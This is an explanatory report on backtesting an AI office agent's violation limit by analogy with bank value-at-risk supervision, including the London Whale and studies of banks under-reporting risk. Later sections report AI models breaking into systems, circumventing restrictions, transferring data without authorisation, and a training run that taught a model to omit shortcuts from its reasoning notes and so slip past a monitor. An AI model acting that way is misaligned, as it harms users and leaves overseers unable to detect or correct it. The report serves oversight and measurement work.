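The banks' caution also didn't protect them when markets changed. Almost all the exceptions that Berkowitz and O'Brien found occurred between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. They compared the banks' forecasts with a simple GARCH model, which predicts tomorrow's volatility from the size of recent gains and losses. In those three months, the GARCH forecasts rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks with exceptions. The banks' own forecasts ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher than before. Over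 the whole period, the GARCH model gave comparable protection with a lower average VaR, although it didn't use data on the banks' current positions.

### The 2007–09 financial crisis

The financial crisis produced the same pattern on a larger scale. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007 the banks had almost no exceptions. After that, three had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two had them on 5% and 10%. A 10% rate is 25 exceptions a year, and the red zone begins at ten.

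Over the entire period, however, the rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%, because the quiet years offset the bad ones. The clustering test rejected all five banks' models. A supervisor who looked only at the long-run rate would have approved four models that failed in the bad years.

The banks' forecasts took months to adjust. Most of the five used historical simulation, which applies past price changes to today's positions. The five banks' price histories averaged about three years, or 750 trading days. A 99% VaR based on that much history is roughly the eighth-worst loss. If losses suddenly become larger than any in those three years, the VaR reaches the new level only after about eight of them, and each of the eight is an exception. The banks also added new market data with an average delay of about a month.

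GARCH forecasts had fewer exceptions in the crisis and no significant clustering, but still had too many exceptions. They also overreacted to large one-day losses. In addition, managers can't use a model based only on a bank's total results to identify which positions are causing the risk.

### March 2020

Exceptions surged again when markets fell at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 exceptions at nine of the most important US banks in the first quarter of 2020, or 6.3 per bank. Accurate models would have produced about six at all nine banks combined. The hypothetical losses on those days totaled $6.3 billion. The largest banks still made money on their trading in March, because profits on new trades more than covered the losses on existing positions.

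Abboud and colleagues concluded that extreme markets, rather than poor models, were mainly to blame. The VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, rose by 24.9 points in one day. Even in 2007–09, it rose by more than 7 points on only one day in a hundred. They also tested simple VaR models on an equal mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best model had 6 exceptions in the quarter and the worst had 11, so the banks' average looks reasonable by comparison. But Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that banks' forecasts tend to be cautious, which may have kept their count down. The comparison also shows only that other models based on past prices failed too, and is little evidence of whether the banks had enough capital.

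Without intervention, the exceptions would have raised US banks' capital requirements by about $3.3 billion, or 9% of their market risk capital. Regulators feared that banks would respond by trading and lending less, which would deepen the downturn. They first capped each bank's multiplier at its end-2019 level, and later excluded all exceptions from 6 to 27 March. Exceptions outside those dates still counted, because regulators traced most of them to month-end accounting adjustments or risks specific to one bank.

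Other supervisors chose different forms of relief. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks offset the increase by holding less capital for risks that their VaR left out. The ECB (2020), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, temporarily lowered the part of the multiplier that supervisors set for each bank. ISDA, a trade association for the derivatives industry, welcomed this but objected that some banks might get little relief because this part wasn't directly linked to exceptions. It also reported that Swiss regulators had frozen the multiplier from February to July.

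These decisions were consistent with the 1996 framework, which had allowed for a sudden change in markets. The current rules extend the idea to trading desks, which may keep using their models if accurate models at several banks produce many exceptions at once. Raising every bank's capital requirement during a crisis could well do more harm than good. But such relief weakens the incentive to build models that respond quickly, since a bank whose model fails along with its competitors' can expect leniency. The US approach limited this danger by making the exemption short and examining the exceptions before and after it.

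## How can a violation limit be checked after release?

After release, the company can backtest the office agent's limit much as supervisors backtest a bank's value at risk, by counting violations and comparing the count with what the limit allows. An agent exactly at the limit averages 20 violations a year, while an accurate bank model averages only 2.5 exceptions. The larger expected count makes it easier to tell a bad agent from a good one.

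### Zones for the office agent

The Basel Committee's 1996 framework extends its zones to other sample sizes by the same rule: amber begins where an accurate model's chance of that many exceptions or fewer reaches 95%, and red where it reaches 99.99%. Applied to the office agent's limit of 1 in 100,000, with violations following a Poisson distribution, the rule gives:

| Period | Average at the limit | Amber begins at | Red begins at | Agent at the limit leaves green | Agent at twice the limit stays green |
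|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1.67 | 4 | 8 | 9% | 57% |
| Quarter | 5 | 9 | 15 | 7% | 33% |
| Year | 20 | 28 | 39 | 5% | 1.9% |

A month of monitoring is too short to detect an agent that commits violations at twice the limit, but it is usually long enough to detect a much higher rate. An agent at five times the limit stays in the green zone for the month only about 3% of the time. Over a year, an agent at twice the limit nearly always leaves the green zone, and it reaches the red zone about 58% of the time. If a bank's losses exceed its forecasts twice as often as they should, the bank stays in the green zone in 44% of years.

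The 12-month window that bank supervisors use can hide a recent fault in an agent. If the violation probability doubles in the last quarter, the 12-month count averages 15 + 10 = 25 and stays green about 70% of the time, while the last quarter's count alone stays green 33% of the time. The company should therefore check both windows, even though this will cause a few more false alarms.

As in banking, a count overstates the evidence if many violations share one cause, such as a fraudulent email that reaches every customer. Recording the cause of each violation shows whether a high count comes from one fault, which the company may be able to fix that day, or from many unrelated mistakes.

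### One severe error outweighs decades of clean operation

The severe limit of 5 in a billion allows an average of 0.01 catastrophic payments a year. An agent at that limit has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and an agent at ten times the limit has a 37% chance. Ten years without a catastrophic payment is therefore only weak evidence that an agent meets the limit.

A single catastrophic payment is much more informative than a clean year. The chance of at least one in a year is 1% for the agent at the limit and 9.5% for the agent at ten times the limit, so a year with one is 9.6 times as likely under the higher rate. A clean year is only 1.09 times as likely under the lower rate, so it would take about 25 clean years to cancel the evidence from one catastrophic payment.

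Basel's rule does not work at such low rates. Over one year, the amber zone would begin at zero violations, because an agent at the limit has more than a 95% chance of a year without a violation, and the red zone would begin at one. The company can instead stop the agent after any wrong payment above $1 million. This would interrupt an agent at the limit about once a century, which is a small disruption.

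Blocked payments provide evidence much sooner. In arguing that it meets the severe limit, the company assumes that the agent attempts such a payment in at most 1 in 100,000 episodes. The approval system logs the attempts it stops, and the company can judge their number using the zones in the table. The company can test the approvers separately by sending them wrong payments it has created.

### Violations that nobody notices

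A company can only count the violations it finds. If its monitoring catches a share r of them, then on average

count = r × p × N, so p is about count ÷ (r × N).

With r at 50%, an agent at twice the limit has 20 known violations a year, so it appears to be exactly at the limit. It would stay green in 95% of years under the uncorrected zones. To correct for this, the company should expect 10 known violations from an agent at the limit, which moves the start of amber to 15 and the start of red to 24. The agent at twice the limit then stays green in about 10% of years, compared with 1.9% under perfect detection.

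One way to measure r is to plant known violations, for example in copies of old transcripts, and see how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 80 of 100, r is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. A count of 18 detected violations then implies an actual total of between 21 and 25. Staff can plant only the kinds of violation they have thought of, so r is probably lower for other kinds.

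Auditing episodes that the monitoring did not flag can reveal such surprises, but a plain random sample is inefficient. If an agent at the limit has 10 missed violations among 2 million episodes a year, a random audit of 10,000 episodes has about a 5% chance of including even one. Auditors should instead concentrate on risky episodes, such as payments to new recipients. If they check a random tenth of these, each missed violation they find represents about ten in that group.

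Customer complaints give a rougher estimate of r. If customers report 10 violations and monitoring had already caught 6 of them, r is about 60%. The true value may be lower, because customers and monitoring software are both more likely to notice obvious violations.

A few known cases provide little evidence about r. Anthropic used a Claude model to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts in a wider search for break-ins by its models, and the search found all four known incidents again. But a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

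Detection can also be worst for the violations that matter most. When Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor on the incidents, it caught all except the one Anthropic considered most concerning. The office company should therefore estimate r separately for severe violations.

### Violations found late

Counts for recent periods are provisional because some violations are discovered late. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and one of the four break-ins happened in January 2026 but Anthropic didn't find it until August. If every violation took 72 days to discover, a count on the last day of a 91-day quarter would cover only the first 19 days. It would show about one violation instead of five for an agent at the limit. An agent at five times the limit would show about five, so it would appear to be at the limit.

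The company should count each violation in the quarter when it happened and update the counts for past quarters as reports come in. For the latest period, it can treat reporting delay as another cause of missed violations. Suppose it would expect to find 1.67 violations eventually for an agent at the limit. If 60% of the violations it eventually finds are found within a month, a month-old record should contain about 1.67 × 60%, or one violation. Insurers use much the same method to estimate claims that customers have not yet reported.

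### When an update starts a new record

A model update can change the violation probability substantially. In a simulation of one break-in, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how closely the simulation reflects real use, but the difference is large enough that one version's record can't be assumed to hold for the next.

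But if the office company updates its agent every month and starts afresh with each version, it will have only about 167,000 episodes per version, which is too few even for the zero-failure test.

Whether to pool old and new episodes depends on what the company wants to know. To find out whether customers suffered more violations this year than the limit allows, it should count episodes from every version, since customers were exposed to all of them. But a pooled count can be misleading about whether the current version meets the limit. Suppose the agent runs at half the limit for eleven months, and then an update raises its violation rate to five times the limit for the last month. If traffic is the same each month, the average for the year is still only 87.5% of the limit.

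Episodes from an old version can reasonably count towards a new version's record if the change, such as a new page layout, could not plausibly affect violations, and if the definition of a violation and the monitoring stayed the same. For less trivial changes, the company can run both versions on the same recorded tasks and compare what they do.

The violation counts provide another check. Suppose the old version committed 10 violations in a million episodes and the new one 5 in 167,000. The new version accounts for a seventh of the episodes, so if the two were equally safe, each of the 15 violations would have a 1 in 7 chance of belonging to it. The chance that five or more belonged to it would be only about 5%, which is a good reason to keep the records apart. A less striking result wouldn't show that the versions are equally safe, because the counts are small.

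Behaviour can also change without an update. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, point to changed prompts, new kinds of input and attackers who learn an agent's boundaries. They propose comparing an agent's recent mix of actions, P, with a reference mix, Q, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(i) × ln[P(i)/Q(i)].

D is zero if the mixes are identical. If the office agent used to spend 60% of its actions reading, 30% drafting and 10% sending, and now spends 50%, 30% and 20%, D is about 0.047. Because this check uses every action and not just the rare violations, it can reveal a change within days. A clear shift is a reason to start a separate record, but it may be harmless, for example because customers send more invoices at the end of the tax year. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested their system quantitatively.

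### Checking every day without constant false alarms

Basel's zones work for a count taken on a date fixed in advance. If the company applied the rule to each day's violations, amber would begin at one and red at two. An agent with a violation rate exactly at the limit would then be amber on about 19 days a year and have at least one red day in 41% of years. Even with monthly checks, it would have at least one amber month in 67% of years. But a sensible manager who sees five wrong payments in a week will act before the end of the quarter.

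An anytime-valid test lets the company check the results as often as it likes. The test tracks the evidence with an *e-process*, which works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the agent is above its limit. The odds are fair for an agent exactly at the limit, so if the agent meets the limit, the gambler can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is then at most α. For example, if the company raises the alarm at $20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

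To test for an agent at twice the limit, the company can use

E = 2^k × [(1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε)]^(n − k), which is about 2^k × e^(−nε),

where k is the number of violations in n episodes. Each violation doubles E, and every 100,000 episodes divide it by about 2.7. After a month, seven violations give 128 × 0.189 = 24 and raise the alarm, while six give 12 and do not. The alarm needs 12 violations after a quarter and 34 after a year. These numbers are higher than the amber thresholds of 4, 9 and 28, which is the price of being able to look at any time. An agent at twice the limit would raise the alarm after about five months on average, and one at ten times the limit after about ten days.

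A long clean record makes this test slow to react. After a million clean episodes, E is about 1/22,000, so a fault that appeared then would have to cause at least 19 violations to trigger the alarm. Restarting the test with each update solves this, provided the restarts share the 5% between them. One way is to give restart number j a share of 6/(π²j²), since these shares add up to 100% over all possible restarts. The first three restarts get 61%, 15% and 7%, which sets their alarm levels at 33, 132 and 296.

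*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses these shares in a method that works in the opposite direction, gathering evidence that a system is safe enough to act. Its main example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the answers released by its AI model to fail an automatic check of dosages and guidelines. The method releases an answer only if its confidence score passes a threshold. It keeps an e-process for each of 15 possible thresholds, which rises when an answer that passes the threshold also passes the check, and falls when such an answer fails the check. The system uses the most permissive threshold that has enough evidence, or withholds every answer if none does.

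Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 480 simulated streams of questions from medicine, law, finance and other fields. The share of failures among released answers never exceeded the set limit. At the limits they chose for their main comparison, the method released about 53% of answers on average, while conformal risk control withheld every answer on six of the eight question sets. The method also stayed within the limit in 100 runs with models that kept training between rounds, and when the questions came in deliberately difficult orders. However, it withheld every answer in 9 of the 16 settings with difficult orders, although they write in the abstract that it kept releasing answers in all 16.

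In its current form, the method would not work for the office agent. The budgets in the experiments ranged from 5% to 40%, and the size of each bet depends on the budget. With a budget of 1 in 100,000, each clean episode would raise E by one part in 10 billion, so E would take about 30 billion clean episodes, or 15,000 years, to reach even $20 for a single threshold. Always making the largest bet the method permits would reduce this to about 600,000 episodes. The method also needs a check that gives a definite result for each answer, and no program can reliably determine whether a customer authorised an email.

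### What developers publish

AI developers have started to publish cases of misbehaviour, but a list of cases does not give a violation rate. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Six cases would be a rate of 1 in a million if OpenAI's models had run 6 million episodes in that time, or 1 in a billion if they had run 6 billion. The six are also examples that met the company's criteria for disclosure, so the true number of violations could be much higher.

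Anthropic's October report on unintended actions has the same limitation when used to estimate rates. Such reports are valuable because they show what can go wrong, and other companies can add those cases to their own definitions and tests. But they are a poor way to compare developers, since the company that searches hardest will tend to have the longest list.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring, with people responding to what they find. OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Tests like these can measure r, the detection share. Outsiders would need r and the number of episodes to estimate risk from a count of incidents.

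Some system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, do contain rates. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000. A completion is a single response by the model, while the office agent's limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to a whole episode, which can contain many completions. With five completions per episode, the bound on unauthorised transfers equals that limit, and with ten it is 1 in 50,000, twice the limit. Any violations that the monitoring missed would raise these figures.

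Anthropic's search for break-ins comes closer to a backtest because it has a fairly clear definition, a count and an exposure. But the count could be four incidents or seven runs, since one incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same target. The incidents involved four models, and calculating a rate for any one of them would require the number of transcripts that model produced.

### The minimum record

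To backtest its limit, the office company needs six pieces of information for each version and period. The entries in this table are hypothetical:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Irreversible action the user did not authorise; wording unchanged since January |
| Exposure | 500,000 episodes |
| Count | 6 violations found |
| Detection share | 80% (80 of 100 planted cases) |
| Version | One version throughout, including model, instructions and tools |
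| Dates | Violations from July to September, counted in mid-December |

The estimated violation probability is 6 ÷ (0.8 × 500,000), or 1.5 in 100,000, which is above the limit. But with 80% detection, an agent at the limit would average four detected violations and amber would begin at eight, so this version is still green with six. If the company had ignored the detection share, it would have estimated 1.2 in 100,000. It could not have estimated a probability at all without knowing the exposure.

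## How do risk limits get gamed?

A company that keeps its own record of violations can meet its limit without making its agent any safer. It decides what counts as a violation, where an episode begins and ends, and which program looks for violations, and each choice changes the estimated violation probability. Banks have faced the same temptation since supervisors first let them calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Many of the choices that lowered those requirements broke no rule, and some were errors rather than dishonesty.

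### A limit can make the worst losses larger

A limit on how often losses occur can lead even an honest trader to lose more in the worst cases. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, proved this for a trader who wants the best expected result but whose final wealth W must satisfy

P(W ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − ε.

The trader can insure against any future state of the market, and insurance costs most for the worst states. In good markets, the trader's wealth varies with the market, much as it would without a limit. In moderately bad markets, the trader buys just enough insurance to finish at the floor. The trader buys no insurance for the worst markets, which have a total probability of exactly ε. Paying for the insurance on the moderately bad markets leaves the trader poorer in the worst ones than a trader with no limit.

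In Basak and Shapiro's model, a value at risk (VaR) rule limits the probability that a trader's wealth ends up below a floor. A small shortfall uses up as much of that probability as a disaster does, so the trader never ends up slightly below the floor and saves the allowance for the states that are most expensive to insure. Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of the losses instead. A trader under that rule loses less in bad markets than one with no limit, and for reasonable parameter values, expected losses under the VaR rule can be several times larger.

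The result depends on strong assumptions, including that prices move smoothly and that the trader can insure against anything. According to *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, sudden price jumps push the investor towards insuring against all bad states, which makes the problem less severe. Both papers model a perfectly calculating investor, so they aren't evidence of how real traders behave.

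The office company could end up in a similar position without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose its agent would commit 40 violations a year without checks, 20 costing $1,000 each and 20 costing $900,000 each. Preventing a small error costs $500, and preventing a large one costs $5,000 because an expert has to read the contract. The cheapest way to meet the limit of 20 is to spend $10,000 preventing all the small errors, which leaves $18 million of losses. Preventing the large errors instead would also leave 20 violations, but it would cost $100,000 and leave only $20,000 of losses.

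Daníelsson (2001) points out in *The Emperor has no Clothes* that a bank can also lower its VaR with options. It buys protection against losses just beyond the VaR it would like to report, and sells protection against losses beyond its current VaR. For example, suppose a bank's losses exceed $10 million on 1% of days, so its 99% VaR is $10 million. Losses average $15 million on those days, and on another 3% of days they fall between $6 million and $10 million, averaging $8 million. The bank buys one option that covers its losses beyond $6 million, and sells three that each require it to pay out the amount by which its losses exceed $10 million. If options are priced at their average payout, the one it buys costs $150,000 a day, which is also what the three it sells bring in. The trades lower the bank's 99% VaR to $6 million but raise its average loss on the worst 1% of days to $21 million.

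| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | $10 million | $6 million |
| Average loss on the worst 1% of days | $15 million | $21 million |
| Loss on a day that would have cost $20 million | $20 million | $36 million |

In a hypothetical example, a bank cuts its reported risk by 40% while greatly increasing its losses on its worst days. Daníelsson notes that the rule would allow this, and that a limit on expected shortfall would prevent it.

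Daníelsson also adapts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1974 law that a statistical relationship breaks down once people use it for policy. In Daníelsson's version, a risk model breaks down when regulators use it. This can happen even if no one cheats. When markets fell in 1998, many banks with similar models breached their limits at the same time and sold the same assets, which drove prices down further.

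### The London Whale

The best-documented case of a bank changing its risk measure to get under a limit is JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" episode, in which the bank lost more than $6.2 billion in 2012. Senator Carl Levin summarised his subcommittee's investigation in a letter to bank regulators, the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013).

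The losses came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits. Its London traders bought and sold credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. In the early summer of 2011, a manager there asked the office's senior quantitative analyst, Patrick Hagan, for new VaR models that would give lower figures.

In December 2011, the bank's senior management told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to calculate a bank's required capital. Selling positions would have cost an estimated $400 million to $516 million. The same manager proposed a cheaper plan, which would cut risk-weighted assets by about $7 billion by changing three models and by only $2 billion by changing the positions. A presentation in January put the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $40.3 billion under the bank's standard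 model and $20.9 billion under the office's own. Hagan later told investigators that he had considered the lower figure unrealistic.

That same month, the office exceeded its own VaR limit and the limit for the entire bank for four days in a row. Staff hurried the new VaR model through approval instead of reducing the positions, and told colleagues to expect a 44% reduction in VaR. The bank's model reviewers approved the model with questions still open. On the model's first day in use, the reported VaR fell by 50%, and both breaches disappeared.

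The new model let the traders take larger positions, and the face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion between January and March. The old model would have shown further breaches, but the new one showed none.

Another of the bank's models did show the growing risk. At the end of February, its estimate of how much the office could lose in a very bad year reached $6.3 billion, having more than tripled in under seven weeks. A senior risk manager called the result "garbage" but later testified that it had turned out to be accurate.

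In March, Hagan proposed dividing the derivatives between two trading books, each subject to a different capital formula, to minimize the total capital requirement. He described the rules as an "immensely arbitrary and complicated formula". Colleagues told him not to put such proposals in writing, but the bank's analysts helped him find the best division. They required each position to stay in the book to which the office first assigned it.

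The bank withdrew the new VaR model in May, and the office's reported VaR nearly doubled. Staff had been entering trading data by hand into spreadsheets, and faulty formulas had made the risk look smaller. The bank also found that traders had overvalued their positions, and added $660 million to the first quarter's losses.

The office wanted a lower number, but its complaint about the old model was reasonable. Hagan told investigators that losses should have exceeded the old VaR on at least 5 days in 100, yet hadn't done so once in the previous year. If the days were independent, the chance of that with an accurate model would be about 1 in 370,000. The old model was probably too cautious for the calm market of 2011, which made it easy to argue for a replacement just when the caution was becoming useful. The spreadsheet errors may have been accidental, but people have little reason to look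 for errors once they have the answer they wanted.

The weaknesses went beyond one office. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found that JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that its own reviewers had rejected. The reviewers had too little standing to get the documents they asked for or to stop anyone from using a model.

### Do banks understate risk when capital is short?

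In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) looked for a pattern of under-reporting across 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, using 497 quarterly reports of value-at-risk (VaR) exceptions from 2002 to 2013.

Counting exceptions helps separate risk-taking from misreporting. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only 1% of days. If exceptions become more common when a bank is short of capital, its reported VaR has probably not kept up with its risk.

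After a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an overall average of 0.54. The calculation compares each bank with its own average and allows for market-wide shocks in each quarter, so poor models at some banks or the financial crisis alone can't explain the result. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading operations, after a fall in the bank's share price, and when the whole financial system was under stress.

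Another possible explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the crisis and lost both their capital and the accuracy of their models at the same time. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the line between the green and yellow zones, where supervisors start to raise a bank's capital requirement. A fifth exception within a year puts a bank over the line, so a bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank already over the line has less to lose. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

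A bank with five recent exceptions may have a slightly worse model than one with four, but that would hardly explain a fivefold difference. The motive is still an inference from a pattern, and most of the exceptions happened in 2007–09. The result is good evidence that incentives affected reported risk, but 1.17 may not hold for other banks and periods.

The banks had a lot of money at stake. Begley and colleagues estimate that trading risk accounted for an average of $1.67 billion of required capital per bank in 2008, or about half of what the banks paid in dividends. They also found that when capital was low, reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility, as one would expect if banks used their discretion over volatility estimates to keep VaR down. Danielsson and Zhou conclude that a bank can easily understate its VaR on purpose without violating the regulations.

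### The same borrower, different ratings

Banks' loan models provide a different kind of evidence, because banks have to estimate each borrower's probability of default and investigators can later see who defaulted. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used records of individual loans in Germany to compare loans already under a bank's internal model with loans still waiting for approval. The comparison was possible because supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time.

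Banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans already under internal models, but more of those loans defaulted. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues estimated that actual default rates exceeded the banks' predictions by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or 50 to 100 extra defaults per 10,000 loans. Banks that stood to gain more from low estimates understated the risk by more, which an innocent modelling error would not explain.

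Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the risk. Since the banks were rating the same borrower, the difference can't come from some having safer customers.

But disagreement alone isn't evidence of gaming. In 2013 the Basel Committee published an exercise in which 32 large banks rated the same governments, banks and companies. The differences could move some banks' capital ratios by up to 2 percentage points either side of a 10% benchmark, although most banks were within 1 point. Honest modellers can disagree this much about borrowers that rarely default. Daníelsson found a similar spread when he tested standard VaR models, with nothing to gain from a low figure. One common type of model, applied to a single American share index,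 produced anywhere from 9% too few exceptions to 46% too many.

This uncertainty makes gaming hard to prove. If several defensible models give different estimates, a bank can choose the lowest and defend its choice on technical grounds. Only a link between the errors and the bank's incentives, like the one in the German and syndicated loan data, suggests gaming.

### Banks that overstated their risk

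Many banks have instead overstated their risk. Studies from before the financial crisis found that VaR forecasts in the United States and Canada were usually too high, and Begley and colleagues' data show the same. From 2002 to 2006, the banks in their sample averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, when accurate models would have produced 0.63.

The same incentives can lead a bank to overstate VaR at some times and understate it at others. In calm years with plenty of capital, overstating VaR costs a bank little and keeps it out of trouble with its supervisor. When capital is scarce, a low VaR saves money immediately, while any penalty comes later, if at all. Models that adjust slowly would also produce forecasts that are too high in calm markets and too low in a crisis, even if no bank were gaming them. That probably explains much of the swing in the average, but not why exceptions rose most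 at the banks that were short of capital.

A measure that overstates risk can also be gamed. A bank can later "correct" the model to make room for more risk under the same limit, as JPMorgan did. Similarly, if the office company's monitoring counted many harmless emails as violations, the company could offset a rise in real violations by removing those false alarms from the count in the same month. It should therefore correct false alarms as soon as it finds them and revise the earlier counts too.

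### Remedies and what they cost

Supervisors respond to exceptions by raising the multiplier that turns VaR into required capital, but this penalty does little more than cancel the benefit of underreporting. Suppose a bank has a true VaR of $100 million and reports $80 million. Under the 1996 rules, with a multiplier of 3, it holds $240 million of capital instead of $300 million. If its results are normally distributed, it will average about eight exceptions a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75 and its capital to $300 million. The bank then holds what accurate reporting would have required from the start, but it held $60 million less until the exceptions accumulated. To deter underreporting, the penalty would have to exceed the bank's gain, but a heavier penalty would also hit accurate banks that were unlucky and make overstating VaR even more attractive.

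A floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low risk estimate. Under the final Basel III rules, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion, so it gains nothing by lowering its models' figure further. The floor applies to the whole bank, so a single office can still reduce its own figure if the bank's total stays above the floor. The floor also penalises banks with safe loans. A bank whose true figure is $60 billion could switch to riskier loans that raise it to $72.5 billion without needing more capital.

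The profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks whether a risk model accounts for a trading desk's ordinary results, makes it harder to leave a risk out of the model. It requires a lot of data, and it can fail a good model on a desk whose positions nearly cancel out, because small pricing differences are then large relative to the desk's daily results. For risks with too little price data to model, the Basel rules set a separate capital charge. This keeps banks from filling the gaps with convenient guesses, but it also makes trading more expensive in thin markets, where more trading might produce the missing data.

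The bluntest remedy is to stop letting banks use internal models. Levin asked regulators to promote standardised models and limit banks' discretion, and Daníelsson thought in 2001 that crude capital ratios might be the only feasible rule. In March 2026, US regulators proposed dropping internal models for credit and operational risk while making them easier to use for market risk.

Treating these risks differently makes statistical sense because flaws in their models take different amounts of time to detect. A trading desk produces a result every day, so a bank can detect a poor VaR model within a year or two, while detecting a poor loan model may take a full recession and detecting a poor operational risk model may take decades. But the London Whale's model was a market risk model, and daily results didn't lead the bank to stop using it in time. Standard formulas are harder to manipulate,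 but they assign the same capital charge to different risks. If two borrowers carry the same charge, a bank has a reason to lend to the riskier one, which pays more interest.

### How an AI company could do the same

Most of the comparisons between banks and AI agents are inferences. The table separates them from what investigators or developers have documented.

| Route | Counterpart in banking | Evidence from banks | Evidence from AI agents |
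|---|---|---|---|
| Redefining a violation | Replacing a VaR model during a breach | Documented | Inferred |
| Splitting episodes | Dividing positions between two books to minimise capital | Documented | Inferred |
| Choosing a lenient grader | Using models that the bank's reviewers had rejected | Documented | Inferred |
| Moving harm to unmeasured places | Using options to move losses beyond the VaR | Theoretical example | Inferred |
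| Training the agent to satisfy the measure | No close counterpart | None | Documented in a Google training run |

**Redefining a violation.** Suppose the office agent has committed 28 violations this year, enough to enter the amber zone. Eight were emails to the wrong person that the customer recalled within an hour. Someone suggests that a recalled email isn't irreversible, and the count falls to 20, the average for an agent at the limit. The argument might be right, just as JPMorgan's old model may have been too cautious, but nobody would have raised it in a year with 12 violations. The company can guard against this by applying a new definition only to future periods and reporting the count under both definitions for the first year.

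The limit applies per episode, so the company can lower the violation probability by making episodes shorter. If it starts counting each of the ten steps in a task as an episode, the number of episodes rises from 2 million to 20 million a year, and the same 20 violations become 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000. Merging episodes can also lower the probability if each one contains many violations, because 20 wrong payments in one large batch count as a single episode with a violation. A yearly limit on individual violations, alongside the limit per episode, closes both loopholes. JPMorgan's rule that a position must stay in its original book is a useful precedent, since it at least prevented the bank from dividing its positions differently whenever the numbers changed.

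A company can game a risk limit by choosing a lenient grader, the person or program that decides whether an episode contained a violation. Suppose an agent is limited to 20 violations a year and commits 36. A grader that detects 90% of them finds about 32, while one that detects 50% finds 18. The company can correct for missed violations by dividing the count by the detection rate, but this gives it a reason to overstate that rate. If it tests the weaker grader on obvious planted violations and concludes that it catches 90%, it will estimate 18 ÷ 0.9, or 20 violations, and the agent will appear to be exactly at its limit. The people who choose the grader and plant the test cases should therefore not be the ones whose product launch depends on the result. They also need the power to stop a launch, which JPMorgan's model reviewers lacked in practice.

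A company can meet a risk limit by moving harm to places the limit doesn't measure. The office company counts only irreversible actions that the user didn't authorise, so it could reduce the count by having the agent prepare payments for customers to approve with one click. If customers approve 15 wrong payments a year without reading them, those payments count as authorised and violations fall from 20 to 5, but the customers lose as much money as before. Human approval is still valuable when people really check, so the company shouldn't avoid it. It should also track the total losses that customers report, including losses from payments they approved, and investigate if violations fall but losses don't.

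Begley and colleagues' finding about the yellow zone probably has a parallel here too. If the company faces one fixed penalty for reaching 28 violations, it has little reason to prevent the 29th. A penalty that rises with every violation avoids this problem.

### When the agent learns to satisfy the measure

At a bank, people can game risk limits through their choice of model, books and trades. With AI agents, gaming can also arise from training, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. If the score comes from a monitor, an undetected violation scores the same as no violation, so training can make the agent better at avoiding detection even if nobody intended it.

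*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a task. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which could easily have been mistaken for an improvement. But the penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its notes, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

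This is one company's account of one accidental run, and the shortcuts weren't violations of the kind the office company counts. But the same mechanism would affect any monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning. Suppose such a monitor catches 89% of the office agent's violations before a round of training and 64% afterwards, and the agent commits 28 a year. After the training, the monitor finds about 18. If the company still assumes the monitor catches 89%, it will estimate 20 violations and conclude that the agent is at its limit.

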